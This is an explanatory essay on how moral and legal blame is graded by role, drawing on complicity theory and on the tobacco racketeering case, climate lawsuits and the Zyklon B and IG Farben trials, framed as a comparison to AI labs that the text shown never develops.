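# How blame is divided by role in the tobacco, fossil fuel and arms industries, and whether the same divisions fit AI labs

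## What does it mean to grade blame by role?

Grading blame by role means assigning different amounts of blame to people who contributed to the same harm, according to the part each played. A court does this when it sentences a robber to ten years in prison and the friend who lent him the van to three. Ethicists do it when they ask whether a chemist at a cigarette company, the lawyer who told her to keep her results out of the files, and a salesman who never heard of them are equally to blame.

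Courts and ethicists have had a great deal of practice grading blame by role in the tobacco, fossil fuel and arms industries. People now ask how to do the same for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The comparison is weakened because the gravest harms that people fear from AI are forecasts, whereas epidemiologists have counted the deaths from smoking and arms makers design weapons to kill. A documented harm is an injury that has occurred and that someone can trace, at least statistically, to a product or an act, while a forecast harm is one that someone predicts with some probability but that has not occurred. AI already has some documented harms, and a judgment about those may not hold for the forecast ones.

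### Complicity and joint wrongdoing

Most people who work for a harmful company are at most complicit in the harm, meaning that they contribute to a wrong committed mainly by someone else, the principal wrongdoer. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, is probably the most detailed attempt to measure complicity. It draws on cases like that of the aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps, whose food and medicine kept refugees alive but also strengthened the militias that ran the camps.

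In *On complicity and compromise*, a précis of their book for a medical ethics journal, Lepora and Goodin place complicity between full participation in a wrong and involvement that has no causal effect on it. People who literally cooperate in a wrong are co-principals rather than merely complicit, and each bears full responsibility for the outcome. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, are not complicit, though they may deserve blame on other grounds. In a bank robbery, for example, the lookout is a co-principal because he belongs to the gang. A taxi driver whom the robbers flag down afterwards, and who knowingly drives them away for a share of the money, is complicit.

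Silence can fall on either side of the lower line, depending on whether it contributes to a wrong. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* repeats the book's example of a policeman who ignores a theft because the thief is his brother. If this emboldens the brother to steal again, the policeman has contributed to the next theft.

Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. A person is complicit if she contributes voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that what she contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance of something she can be blamed for not having found out, counts as knowledge for both knowledge conditions. She need not want the wrong to happen or join in it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. A person who meets these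 conditions has "a case to answer", a phrase from the book that Hugo Slim picked out in his review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013), but she has not necessarily acted wrongly overall.

### The four factors and the formula

How much blame she deserves depends, for Lepora and Goodin, on four things.

| Factor | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong (B) | How bad the principal wrong is, leaving aside how blameworthy its author is |
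| Responsibility (R) | Whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the wrong was a wrong |
| Contribution (C) | How central her act was, how close to the harm, how reversible and how often repeated; whether she helped make the plan; how far she and the wrongdoer adjusted to each other |
| Shared purpose (S) | How far her aims overlapped with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she held them, and whether they guided what she did |

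The book's own statement of the formula is in words. As Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, quotes it, blame for an act of complicity is a "function of" these four factors. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, has it in symbols, with CB for the blame:

CB = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Responsibility multiplies both halves of the formula, so where it is zero the blame is zero. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame. Shared purpose adds to blame but isn't required for it, so a person who regrets the whole business can still deserve blame for her contribution.

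The most important step is multiplying the badness of the wrong by the person's contribution to it, as Lepora and Goodin's example of a Nazi postman shows. He delivers mail that includes orders for the Holocaust. His contribution is tiny, but the wrong is so vast that the product may still be high, and his blame with it. With invented numbers, for example, 1 percent of a wrong with a badness of 1,000 is 10, the same as half of a wrong with a badness of 20. This matters for any industry whose possible harms are very large, including AI.

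Separating how bad a wrong is from how much the wrongdoer is to blame also explains cases that puzzle lawyers, in which an accomplice is more to blame than the principal. Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress and Sam acted freely, so Lepora and Goodin find Sam, the accomplice, more to blame.

This approach grades an act by what the person could expect when she acted, so one can grade it without waiting to learn whether the harm came. A back-up assassin who never fires because the first shot kills still makes what Lepora and Goodin call a "potentially essential" contribution, since the first gun might have jammed.

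The formula is shaky as arithmetic because contribution has two definitions that do not obviously agree. Brock quotes the book as treating it as roughly the percentage of the wrong's badness that can be traced to the contributor. Lawford-Smith reports a weighted average of the six elements in the table, scored from 0 to 100. The share of the badness traceable to someone who buys a sweatshop T-shirt must be tiny. Yet Lawford-Smith concludes that consumers probably score high on contribution, because their purchases are habitual and usually irreversible, even though hardly any single purchase is central.

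Shared purpose is another difficulty, because Lepora and Goodin rank it only as "more or less", and one cannot add a ranking to a product of numbers without first choosing a unit. Read literally, the second half of the equation also leaves out the badness of the wrong, so a willing helper's enthusiasm adds no more blame in a massacre than in a petty theft. Slim found the framework "a bit clunky", which seems fair. Lepora and Goodin offer it as a decision heuristic, and it works well as a list of what to ask about a person and which answers can cancel which, but it will not produce a score that two careful people would both reach.

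Blame graded this way is also only *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. Oskar Schindler was complicit because he made armaments for the Nazis, but he did right because he used the factory to save more than a thousand Jewish workers. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) adds that much depends on whether a complicit person then challenges the practice, reduces her part in it, or at least declares her involvement and gives her reasons.

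### Kutz and taking part without making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz considered the airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of planes took part, so the city would have burned without any one crew. The airmen still felt accountable, and they attributed this to what they had done together. Kutz concluded that people are accountable for a collective wrong because they intentionally do their part in it, "independently of the actual difference [they] make" (quoted in Collins and de Haan, *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, 2021).

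Lepora and Goodin can also hold the airmen responsible, though their argument takes more steps. The bombing runs together made up the firebombing, so the crews look like co-principals, and each crew's bombs would have made a difference in some scenario where others failed. But Lepora and Goodin reject Kutz's model of participation because, they argue, people participate in a project from inside it, and much of the help comes from outside.

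The two accounts imply different judgments about some people within a company. One is an employee who works purely for the salary, knows that the product injures its users and has no interest in the firm's aims. Lepora and Goodin would readily blame her, since they require only a knowing contribution. Kutz would find it harder to blame her, because it is unclear that she intends to do her part in any collective project. Another is an enthusiast in a post so marginal that nothing would change if it were empty. Kutz would hold him accountable for the whole wrong, while Lepora and Goodin would find almost no contribution and have little but his attitude to judge. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover knowing participation whatever its causal weight, which would include the salaried employee.

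Critics usually object that Kutz blames people for too much. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who wants to clear a park so that his workmates can play rugby there. He kicks over some picnickers' plates and spits in their salad. If everyone who shares a goal is accountable for what each does to further it, his workmates are accountable for what he did. Kutz can partly answer this objection, because he exempts conduct that no member of the group could reasonably have expected. Collins and de Haan give an example that is harder for him to answer. Three siblings set out to protect the youngest from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the eldest, to their surprise, beats him up. A beating is a foreseeable way of protecting someone, so Kutz's exemption does not obviously apply, and on his view the two who only talked are accountable for the beating too.

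### How a group widens a person's blame

Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of blame, which is what a person is to blame for, from its degree, which is how much she is to blame. A drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely may deserve the same degree of blame, but only the first is to blame for a death.

The scope of a member's blame can cover her own part in what a group did, her part plus some of what others did, or all of it. Collins and de Haan argue that scope grows with how tightly the members are connected by shared intention, influence and common knowledge. The more each person's plans mesh with the others', the more their acts express her will too. Influence also widens scope, so a looter who runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for the taking has more to answer for than one who enters a shop that others have already broken open. Unused influence counts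 as well. If a member could reasonably have talked a colleague out of his contribution but kept quiet, his contribution falls within her scope. Common knowledge means that each member knows what the others intend and knows that they know it. Collins and de Haan accept Kutz's conclusion, that everyone answers for the whole, only where all three connections are at their maximum.

How much blame a person bears depends mostly on their own state of mind and conduct, but the seriousness of the group's wrong limits how high or low it can go. Collins and de Haan illustrate this with figures they acknowledge are invented. Blame for helping to steal a wallet might range from 1 to 20, and blame for helping in a genocide from 2,000 to 3,000. Even the most eager helper in the theft would then be less to blame than the most reluctant helper in the genocide.

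Collins and de Haan observe that many large corporations try to keep junior staff ignorant of the harm they do, which gives those staff small scopes of blame. Staff in open, democratic organisations have large and overlapping scopes. The awkward consequence is that a firm can shield its employees from blame by being secretive. Collins and de Haan reply that the corporation can be to blame for the whole even when no member is, and that a person with a small scope may still deserve a high degree of blame for what lies within it. This reply does not help a victim who wants to know which people to hold to account, though it suggests looking closely at whoever decided that the juniors should not know.

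### The levels of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, ranks four levels of fault by the person's state of mind.

- **Purpose.** A man fells a tree onto his neighbour's shed because he wants the shed gone.
- **Knowledge.** He only wants more light in his kitchen, but he can see that the tree has just one way to fall, and that is onto the shed.
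- **Recklessness.** He thinks the tree will probably miss. He sees a serious chance that it will not, and cuts anyway.
- **Negligence.** He never looks to see where the shed is, as any careful person would have.

The shed is equally flat in all four cases.

Purpose corresponds roughly to Lepora and Goodin's shared purpose, and the lower levels to the knowledge part of responsibility. Negligence is close to culpable ignorance, which is the hardest of these ideas to apply because the fault comes before the harmful act. Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, describes a lifeguard, Anne, who performs standard resuscitation on a drowning infant. The infant dies, but would have lived had she used the technique for infants. Anne did her best at the poolside, but she did not know that technique because she had slipped out of her training for a cigarette, aware that she might miss something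 important. Lepora and Goodin's test is whether a person could have found out the missing fact, and whether she should have spent the time and effort to do so. Philosophers disagree over whether that is enough for blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, they dispute whether a person must be aware that her conduct is wrong to be blameworthy, or whether the capacity for such awareness is enough.

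### Why a job title is only a proxy

None of these accounts bases blame on a job title itself, but a title is evidence of what a person probably knew, what she could control (the power, given by her position, to influence or stop the harmful act), what she contributed and what she wanted. Blame depends on those four things, so the title should be disregarded where it misleads about them.

Stanbury and colleagues discuss fertility clinics that sell "add-ons", costly extra treatments with little evidence behind them. Suppose one such clinic advertises add-ons to every patient and its board urges the doctors to use them routinely. Two doctors there, with the same title and pay, prescribe them every week. One knows how thin the evidence is. The other has read everything a conscientious doctor would read and believes the treatments work, because the manufacturer has hidden the bad results. The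 first doctor is complicit, and her contribution is large, since most add-ons cannot reach a patient without a doctor. The second has done the same thing to her patients but deserves little or no blame.

Other details also change the verdict. A third doctor never prescribes add-ons, knows that colleagues do, and says nothing. Stanbury and colleagues call this acquiescence and think the doctor still has a duty to respond. If the first doctor sat on the board, she would have more to answer for, because she could have opposed the advertising. People with the same title can also differ just as widely in what they want. Lepora and Goodin compare two scientists on a nuclear bomb project, one who helped draw up the plan and one who does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit in making the bomb, but their roles are very different.

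Holding a job can itself increase a person's blame, because the job brings duties. When a swimmer drowns off a crowded beach, every strong swimmer who stood by may be to blame, but Lepora and Goodin blame the lifeguard on duty more. Some professionals argue instead that their role permits acts that would otherwise be wrong. Philosophers call this claim role morality, and lawyers rely on it most.

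### Moral blame, civil liability and criminal guilt

Moral blame, civil liability and criminal guilt are separate verdicts, though people often infer "she should pay" or "she should go to prison" from "she is to blame". Moral blame is a judgment about how a person acted, and anyone may make it. Civil liability is a duty to compensate, which a court usually imposes if the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal guilt exposes a person to punishment, so prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, normally including the level of fault it requires.

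Civil liability can arise with hardly any blame. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified one. She was liable for her instructor's injury even though she could not have met that standard. The legal scholar James Goudkamp called the relationship between moral blame and liability for negligence "spurious" in a 2004 article, which *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) cites in a discussion of teams of people and machines. Employers must also generally pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, however careful the employers have been.

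People can also be to blame where no court will act. English and American common law impose no general duty to rescue strangers, so the swimmers who watched from the beach would usually have no legal duty to help, though the lifeguard might. Legal guilt and blame can also differ in Jim's case. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, and a jury there could convict him of the killing for which Lepora and Goodin would excuse him.

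For people who work in harmful industries, the widest gap concerns helpers who know about a wrong and do not care. Aiding and abetting makes a helper liable for another person's wrong, but legal systems differ on whether the helper must want the wrong or only know about it. The Model Penal Code requires purpose, though its drafters initially regarded the question as open. The statute of the International Criminal Court also requires that an aider act "for the purpose of" facilitating the crime. A dealer who sells rifles to a militia, knows what the militia will do with them and wants only the money might therefore escape that charge, although he clearly meets Lepora and Goodin's test for complicity. He could still be liable under a neighbouring clause on contributions to crimes by a group, which can cover a supplier who merely knows what the group intends. Rethinking SLIC's blog post *An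 arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* points out that commentators often mistake the purpose test for the court's only one.

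## Whom have courts punished in the tobacco, oil and arms industries?

American courts have held cigarette companies liable for deceiving the public about smoking, but none has convicted an executive for it. Climate lawsuits in the United States take a similar approach against oil companies. In the arms trade, courts have convicted individuals. These outcomes are weak evidence that people in the arms trade are more to blame than people in cigarette companies, because much of the difference comes from what prosecutors and claimants could prove and whom the law let them pursue.

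### United States v. Philip Morris

For decades, smokers who sued cigarette companies lost. The companies denied that smoking had caused the illness, or argued that smokers had chosen to take the risk. The second defence was useless against state governments, because they had paid to treat smokers without choosing the risk themselves. More than 40 states sued in the 1990s, according to Sharon Eubanks in *U.S. Federal Tobacco Litigation*, a 2018 statement to a Philippine inquiry. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion, without admitting liability.

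Eubanks later led the federal government's own case, which began on 22 September 1999. The Justice Department's *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999) presented the suit as a way to recover some of the $20 billion or more that the government spent each year on smoking-related disease. In 2000, Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed the claims for medical costs, leaving a claim under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 statute aimed at organised crime.

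RICO forbids running the affairs of an "enterprise", which can be an informal group, through a pattern of racketeering. Two acts of mail or wire fraud can be enough for a pattern. The government therefore had to prove that the companies had a scheme to defraud smokers and that they used letters, press releases or broadcasts to further it. It alleged 148 such acts.

All eleven defendants were organisations: nine cigarette manufacturers and parent companies, and two trade bodies that the manufacturers had created. Kessler released one of the parents because her court had no jurisdiction over it. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit pointed out in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) that RICO applies to both individuals and companies, so the government could have named people too. Kessler defined the enterprise to include the companies' "agents and employees", though none of them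 was a defendant.

The trial, held without a jury, opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months. Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. The government's account began in 1953, when the presidents of five companies met to plan a response to reports linking smoking with cancer and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954, newspapers across the country carried the companies' "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which treated the link as an open question. The companies kept to that position for more than forty years, while their own researchers accepted that smoking causes disease.

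In a 1,683-page opinion issued on 17 August 2006, Kessler found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, secondhand smoke and "light" cigarettes. She also made findings about their lawyers and advertising. The government failed to prove one claim, that the companies deliberately held back safer designs. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment in 2009 but ordered the dismissal of the two trade bodies. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

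The remedy was mild for a fifty-year fraud. Kessler ordered the companies to stop making false claims, drop terms such as "light" and "low tar", publish corrections and open their litigation documents to the public. She imposed no such orders on Liggett, the smallest manufacturer, partly because it had admitted that smoking causes cancer and had helped the authorities against the others.

The government had also sought $280 billion, its estimate of what the companies had earned between 1971 and 2001 from people who were smoking at least five cigarettes a day before they turned 21. The appeals court ruled this out while the trial was still under way. Judge Sentelle (2005), in *United States of America v. Philip Morris Usa Inc*, wrote for a two-to-one majority that RICO lets a court act only "to prevent and restrain" violations, whereas taking back old profits is a remedy for past ones. An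 appeals court in New York had earlier left open the possibility of such orders where the money was still funding the wrongdoing, but Sentelle's majority excluded them altogether. The final judgment therefore took none of the companies' profits from the fraud.

### What happened to the executives

On 14 April 1994, five years before the federal suit, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a committee of Congress. Representative Ron Wyden asked each whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. William Campbell of Philip Morris answered, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes," according to the transcript in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction.

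That December, Congressman Marty Meehan, a former prosecutor, asked the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation. The targets in Meehan (1994), *Meehan Memo*, cover most of the jobs in and around the industry: ten company executives and scientists, five officials of trade and research bodies, a lawyer and his firm, a public relations company, two suppliers, and a ventilation consultancy and its president. Meehan proposed charges including perjury and fraud.

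By September 1996 the investigation had grown to cover whether executives had systematically misled Congress and government agencies, and prosecutors had subpoenaed about a dozen tobacco employees to appear before a grand jury, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*. Three months later the Justice Department decided not to charge the ventilation consultancy, the same newspaper reported in *U.S. Declines to File Charges in Tobacco Probe*. In the summer of 1999 several deadlines for bringing charges passed. Attorney General Janet Reno then closed the investigation on the day she announced the civil suit, the Associated Press reported in *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* (1999). Three weeks later, Philip Morris publicly acknowledged that smoking is addictive.

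Prosecutors rarely explain why they decline to charge someone, so we have to infer their reasons from what they would have had to prove. Perjury was especially difficult to prove because the statute Meehan quoted applies to a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true". A company chemist's memo calling nicotine addictive shows what the chemist believed, and perhaps what the president had heard, but the president could still have disagreed or meant something narrower by "addictive". The US Surgeon General had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction in 1964, and did not formally call nicotine addictive until 1988. By 1994, relying on a narrower meaning was a weak defense, though it may have been enough for reasonable doubt. Wyden had made that defense easier to use by asking about the executives' beliefs.

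Fraud looks more promising. Meehan cited cases in which courts had convicted people of mail fraud for reckless disregard of the truth, a lower level of fault than knowledge. He also argued that prosecutors need not show that any particular smoker was injured. If he was right, they could have tried much the same argument against executives that later succeeded against their employers. But they would have had to meet the criminal standard of proof, which is higher than the civil standard Eubanks had to meet. They also faced time limits that did not keep the civil case from reaching back to the 1950s.

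In July 2004 Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had broken her order to preserve documents. According to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, she barred them from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each of them, $2.75 million in all. The company paid the fine even though she knew who had broken the order.

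Tobacco executives could be convicted of crimes. Leslie Thompson, a sales executive at an affiliate of R.J. Reynolds, went to prison in the United States at about this time for laundering money from cigarettes smuggled into Canada. Prosecutors could trace the scheme's shipments and payments to him. The smuggling did far less harm than the deception about smoking, so convictions are a poor guide to who deserves the most blame.

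### Can a company lie if nobody in it lied?

Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Kessler found that the tobacco companies had committed fraud, but they argued that nobody had shown who intended to deceive. In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) said there was no finding that any individual had said anything he or she believed to be false.

The argument had some basis, because Kessler had relied in places on "collective intent". Under this idea, a company can intend to deceive if its research department knows one thing and its spokesman announces the opposite, even if the spokesman is sincere. The D.C. Circuit doubted that this is sound law. It reasoned that a corporation "only acts and wills by virtue of its employees", so a court must look at the state of mind of the people who made, ordered or approved the statement.

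The appeals court upheld the verdict because Kessler had also found that individual executives had guilty minds. In a television interview in 1971, for example, Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his vice president for research had told him otherwise two years earlier. For most of the statements, the evidence was indirect. Company research established a fact, staff accepted it in internal memoranda, and then a chief executive or head of research publicly denied it. The appeals judges thought it reasonable to infer that people so senior knew what was known inside their companies. These executives had at least been reckless about the truth, which was enough to hold the companies liable.

 

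It is fair to infer from people's rank that they knew something if knowing it was part of their job, as it is for a head of research. The inference is weaker for a regional sales manager, and the D.C. Circuit did not extend it that far. The court also did not convict anyone. Cullman died a few months before the trial began and never had a chance, as a defendant, to answer the finding about him.

### The climate lawsuits

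Eubanks has argued that the oil industry copied the tobacco industry's conduct and that the government should respond as it did to tobacco. In *Testimony of Sharon Y. Eubanks*, given to the Senate Budget Committee, she urged the Justice Department to investigate oil companies, with the civil racketeering case as her model. The current suits come mainly from states, cities and counties, and they also target organisations.

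The most important climate case is *Suncor v. Boulder*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want Suncor and Exxon Mobil to pay towards the local costs of climate change. Colorado's supreme court let the suit go ahead, and the companies asked the US Supreme Court to stop it. The justices heard argument on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by the start of December. Their ruling could settle whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The Trump administration sided with the companies (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). The justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits but doubted whether the suits can be sustained, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*.

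The justices are considering whether federal law prevents states from awarding damages for the effects of worldwide emissions. They do not have to decide whether the companies deceived anyone, much less which employees did. A ruling for either the companies or Boulder would therefore not establish whether any employee was to blame.

*Leon v. Exxon Mobil* differs from the other climate cases because it concerns one death. Juliana Leon died in Washington State during the heatwave of June 2021, and her daughter is suing Exxon, Chevron and other oil companies. It is the first wrongful-death suit against the industry, according to *Judge advances first wrongful death lawsuit against oil industry* (Clark, 2026). The companies argued that the family was really trying to regulate global emissions. Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death* reported that the judge rejected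 that argument in July 2026 and distinguished the case from those brought by cities.

The ruling only lets the case continue. The family must still prove that the companies' conduct contributed to this death. Climate scientists concluded soon after the heatwave that it would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming, which helps with part of that proof, but they cannot say whose decisions inside Exxon or Chevron mattered. Yoder (2026) wrote in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* that oil executives might soon have to defend themselves to a jury, but in *Leon* any damages would come from the companies.

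### Why the arms cases are different

Only the arms trade has produced convictions of individuals for the harm done with its products. The customer's conduct explains this better than the lawfulness of the product, since cigarettes, petrol and most weapons are all lawful. When a militia massacres villagers, the man who sold it rifles may be guilty of aiding and abetting the crime. A smoker who dies of lung cancer has committed no crime that a cigarette chemist could have aided. Prosecutors in tobacco or oil therefore have to find the wrong in the company's own conduct, usually in what it told people.

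The number of victims also matters, though less than one might expect. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year when Meehan wrote. Epidemiologists could count the deaths but could not say which smokers would have quit had they known the truth. That would be a serious obstacle to a homicide charge, but a much smaller one in a fraud case, where the prosecutor has to prove the scheme rather than its effect on a particular smoker.

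War-crimes law was also written to punish individuals. The judges at Nuremberg held in 1946 that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so a prosecutor there who wants to act against an arms company has to charge a person. France proposed including companies when governments negotiated the court's statute in 1998, but the proposal failed.

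Lawyers suing over cigarettes or oil have the opposite incentive, to pursue the company rather than its executives. No executive could have paid $280 billion, and an order against a retired president would not change next year's advertising. These are sensible reasons for suing a company, but they have nothing to do with whether its president was to blame.

### Does blaming the company clear its staff?

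Philosophers who write about oil and climate change have also focused mostly on companies. Henry Shue's *Responsible for What?* (2017) starts from the duty not to harm others. Shue argues that a company should make its product safe or stop selling it once it learns that the product does serious harm when used as intended. The large oil and coal producers kept selling their products for decades after they had reason to know of the harm, so in Shue's view they now owe more than a change of product.

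Marco Grasso argues in *From Big Oil to Big Green* (2022) that oil companies have a duty to repair the harm they have done and a duty to decarbonise. In 2023 he and the researcher Richard Heede put a price on the duty to repair, assigning a third of the expected cost of fossil-fuel warming to producers and the rest to governments and consumers. On that basis the 21 largest companies would owe about $5.4 trillion for the years 2025 to 2050. The Philippines Commission on Human Rights concluded in a 2022 report that corporations can be responsible for human rights violations resulting from climate change, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's summary, *Philippines Commission on Human Rights finds that the world's largest emitters*.

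None of this shows that the staff are blameless. Shue and Grasso are mainly asking who should stop the harm and pay for it, and a company is the obvious answer because it has the money and controls the product. Blame is a different question, and blaming the company does not reduce the blame its employees may deserve. If anything, their conclusion makes it easier to blame employees, because Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity requires a principal wrongdoer, and Shue and Grasso identify one. There is then a prima facie case against an employee who knowingly helps an oil company breach its duties.

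A company also cannot decarbonise unless people inside it decide to. Suppose a board votes on a plan to cut production and rejects it by one vote. Grasso would say that the company has failed in its duty. Each director who voted against the plan could have prevented that failure, so it would be odd to blame the company but not them. It would be odder still given Grasso and Heede's own figures, which assign a share of the cost to ordinary consumers. If someone who fills up her car bears some responsibility, a vice president who plans new oilfields surely does too.

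The best defence of the staff is Collins and de Haan's point that a company can be to blame when none of its members is, for instance because each knew only a harmless part of the whole. Kessler found that top tobacco executives knew the research and denied it anyway, so this defence does not apply to them, but it remains plausible for many people lower down. No court has yet held a trial that would show who knew what in the oil industry, so the defence may also apply to some senior people there.

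## When are engineers, technicians and managers to blame for how a product is used?

Engineers, technicians and managers usually contribute to harm through a product that someone else uses. Courts that have tried them have mostly asked whether each defendant knew what the user was doing and whether her position gave her the power to influence or stop the supply. They have tended to convict people who had both the knowledge and the power, and to acquit people who lacked one or the other. The clearest statement of this test comes from the 1946 trial of three men whose firm sold poison gas.

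### The Zyklon B trial

Tesch and Stabenow was a pest-control firm in Hamburg and the exclusive agent east of the Elbe for Zyklon B, a pesticide that was 99 percent prussic acid. The German army and the SS bought it to kill lice. The SS also used it to murder about 900,000 Jews on their arrival at Auschwitz, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow*, a panel from a memorial exhibition.

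In March 1946 a British military court tried Bruno Tesch, the owner of a firm that sold Zyklon B gas, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a law report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the prosecution charged them with supplying the gas even though they knew it was for killing Allied nationals in concentration camps. The firm took the orders, and the manufacturer sent the gas straight to the camps. The prosecution said Auschwitz was getting nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

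Zyklon B was an ordinary insecticide, so the case against each man depended on what he knew. The most damaging evidence against Tesch came from his own office. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in the autumn of 1942 he had found a report Tesch had dictated after a business trip. According to Sehm, the report described a meeting at which army leaders told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic and that they were thinking of using prussic acid instead. Tesch had suggested gassing people in a closed space, as he did with vermin, and had offered to train SS men to do it. Sehm said he made a note of this and burned it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her the gas was being used to kill people, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was.

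Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer also argued that even a supplier who knew what the gas was being used for would be innocent, because it had legitimate uses. The judge advocate, C. L. Stirling, who advised the officers of the court on the law, did not adopt that argument. He told them to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for.

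Stirling added a condition for Drosihn, a zoologist who spent about half the year travelling, fumigating ships and checking delousing chambers. Drosihn's work had taken him into three concentration camps, and he said he had told Tesch of seeing things there that were contrary to human dignity. The prosecution thought he must have known his superiors' secret. Stirling said that, whatever Drosihn knew, he was not guilty if his junior post had given him no power to affect or stop the deliveries to Auschwitz.

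The court acquitted Drosihn and sentenced the other two to death, and they were executed on 16 May 1946. Drosihn went back to the firm as a partner.

The law report gives no reasons for the verdicts, so Drosihn may have been acquitted because he had no control over deliveries or because there was doubt about what he knew. Stirling's condition makes sense for a charge of supplying, since a man who cannot affect deliveries is hardly supplying anything. But it is too generous as a general rule about blame, because a technician can help a killer in other ways. The prosecution alleged that Drosihn had taught SS men how to use the gas. He denied it, though Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme states that he gave such courses. If a teacher knew his students were murderers, Lepora and Goodin would count the lessons as a substantial contribution, even if he had no control over deliveries.

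### What Weinbacher must have known

Weinbacher had control. He was the firm's *Procurist*, an officer with legal power to act for it, and he ran the business while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year. But no witness said that Weinbacher knew about the killing. He testified that there were too many travel reports to read and that he had seen none about gassing people.

Stirling acknowledged that no conversation or document showed what Weinbacher knew. He said the prosecution's real case was "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". As the deputy who stood in for the owner most of the year, Weinbacher would have had to read the owner's reports to do his job. He also earned a commission on profits, and Stirling asked the officers whether such a man would have constantly watched the sales figures for gas.

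The defence had a good argument that killing even a million people takes far less gas than killing the lice in a large camp, so the murders would not have been noticeable in the accounts. If that is right, the case against Weinbacher depends on whether he read a particular report, and nobody could say that he did.

His lawyer also pointed out that Sehm and the firm's registry clerk, Erna Biagini, claimed to have known, yet nobody had charged them. The control-and-knowledge test explains this fairly well, because Weinbacher could have cancelled an order and Sehm could not. But the test requires both control and knowledge, and the court inferred Weinbacher's knowledge largely from his control. The D.C. Circuit similarly inferred tobacco executives' knowledge from their rank, but it also had internal memoranda to support the inference and was deciding only the companies' liability, whereas the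 inference about Weinbacher led to his execution.

### The directors of IG Farben

Two years later, American judges at Nuremberg refused to draw that inference. Tesch's firm was an agent for Degesch, and the chemical giant IG Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch. Five members of Farben's management board sat on Degesch's eleven-member board, according to the tribunal's judgment. Three of them, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hörlein and Carl Wurster, were among the 23 Farben directors and managers on trial.

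The judges acquitted all three men of the charges over the gas. They found no proof that the men had real influence on how Degesch was run or significant knowledge of what its customers did. They also held that someone could know of large shipments to the camps without knowing their purpose, because any crowded and dirty camp needs insecticide. Weinbacher's lawyer had made much the same argument in Hamburg.

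The tribunal convicted 13 of the 23, on other charges. It found nine guilty of plunder, for taking over chemical plants in occupied countries, and five guilty over slave labour. Fritz ter Meer was convicted of both. The tribunal acquitted everyone of planning aggressive war, of conspiracy and of criminal membership in the SS.

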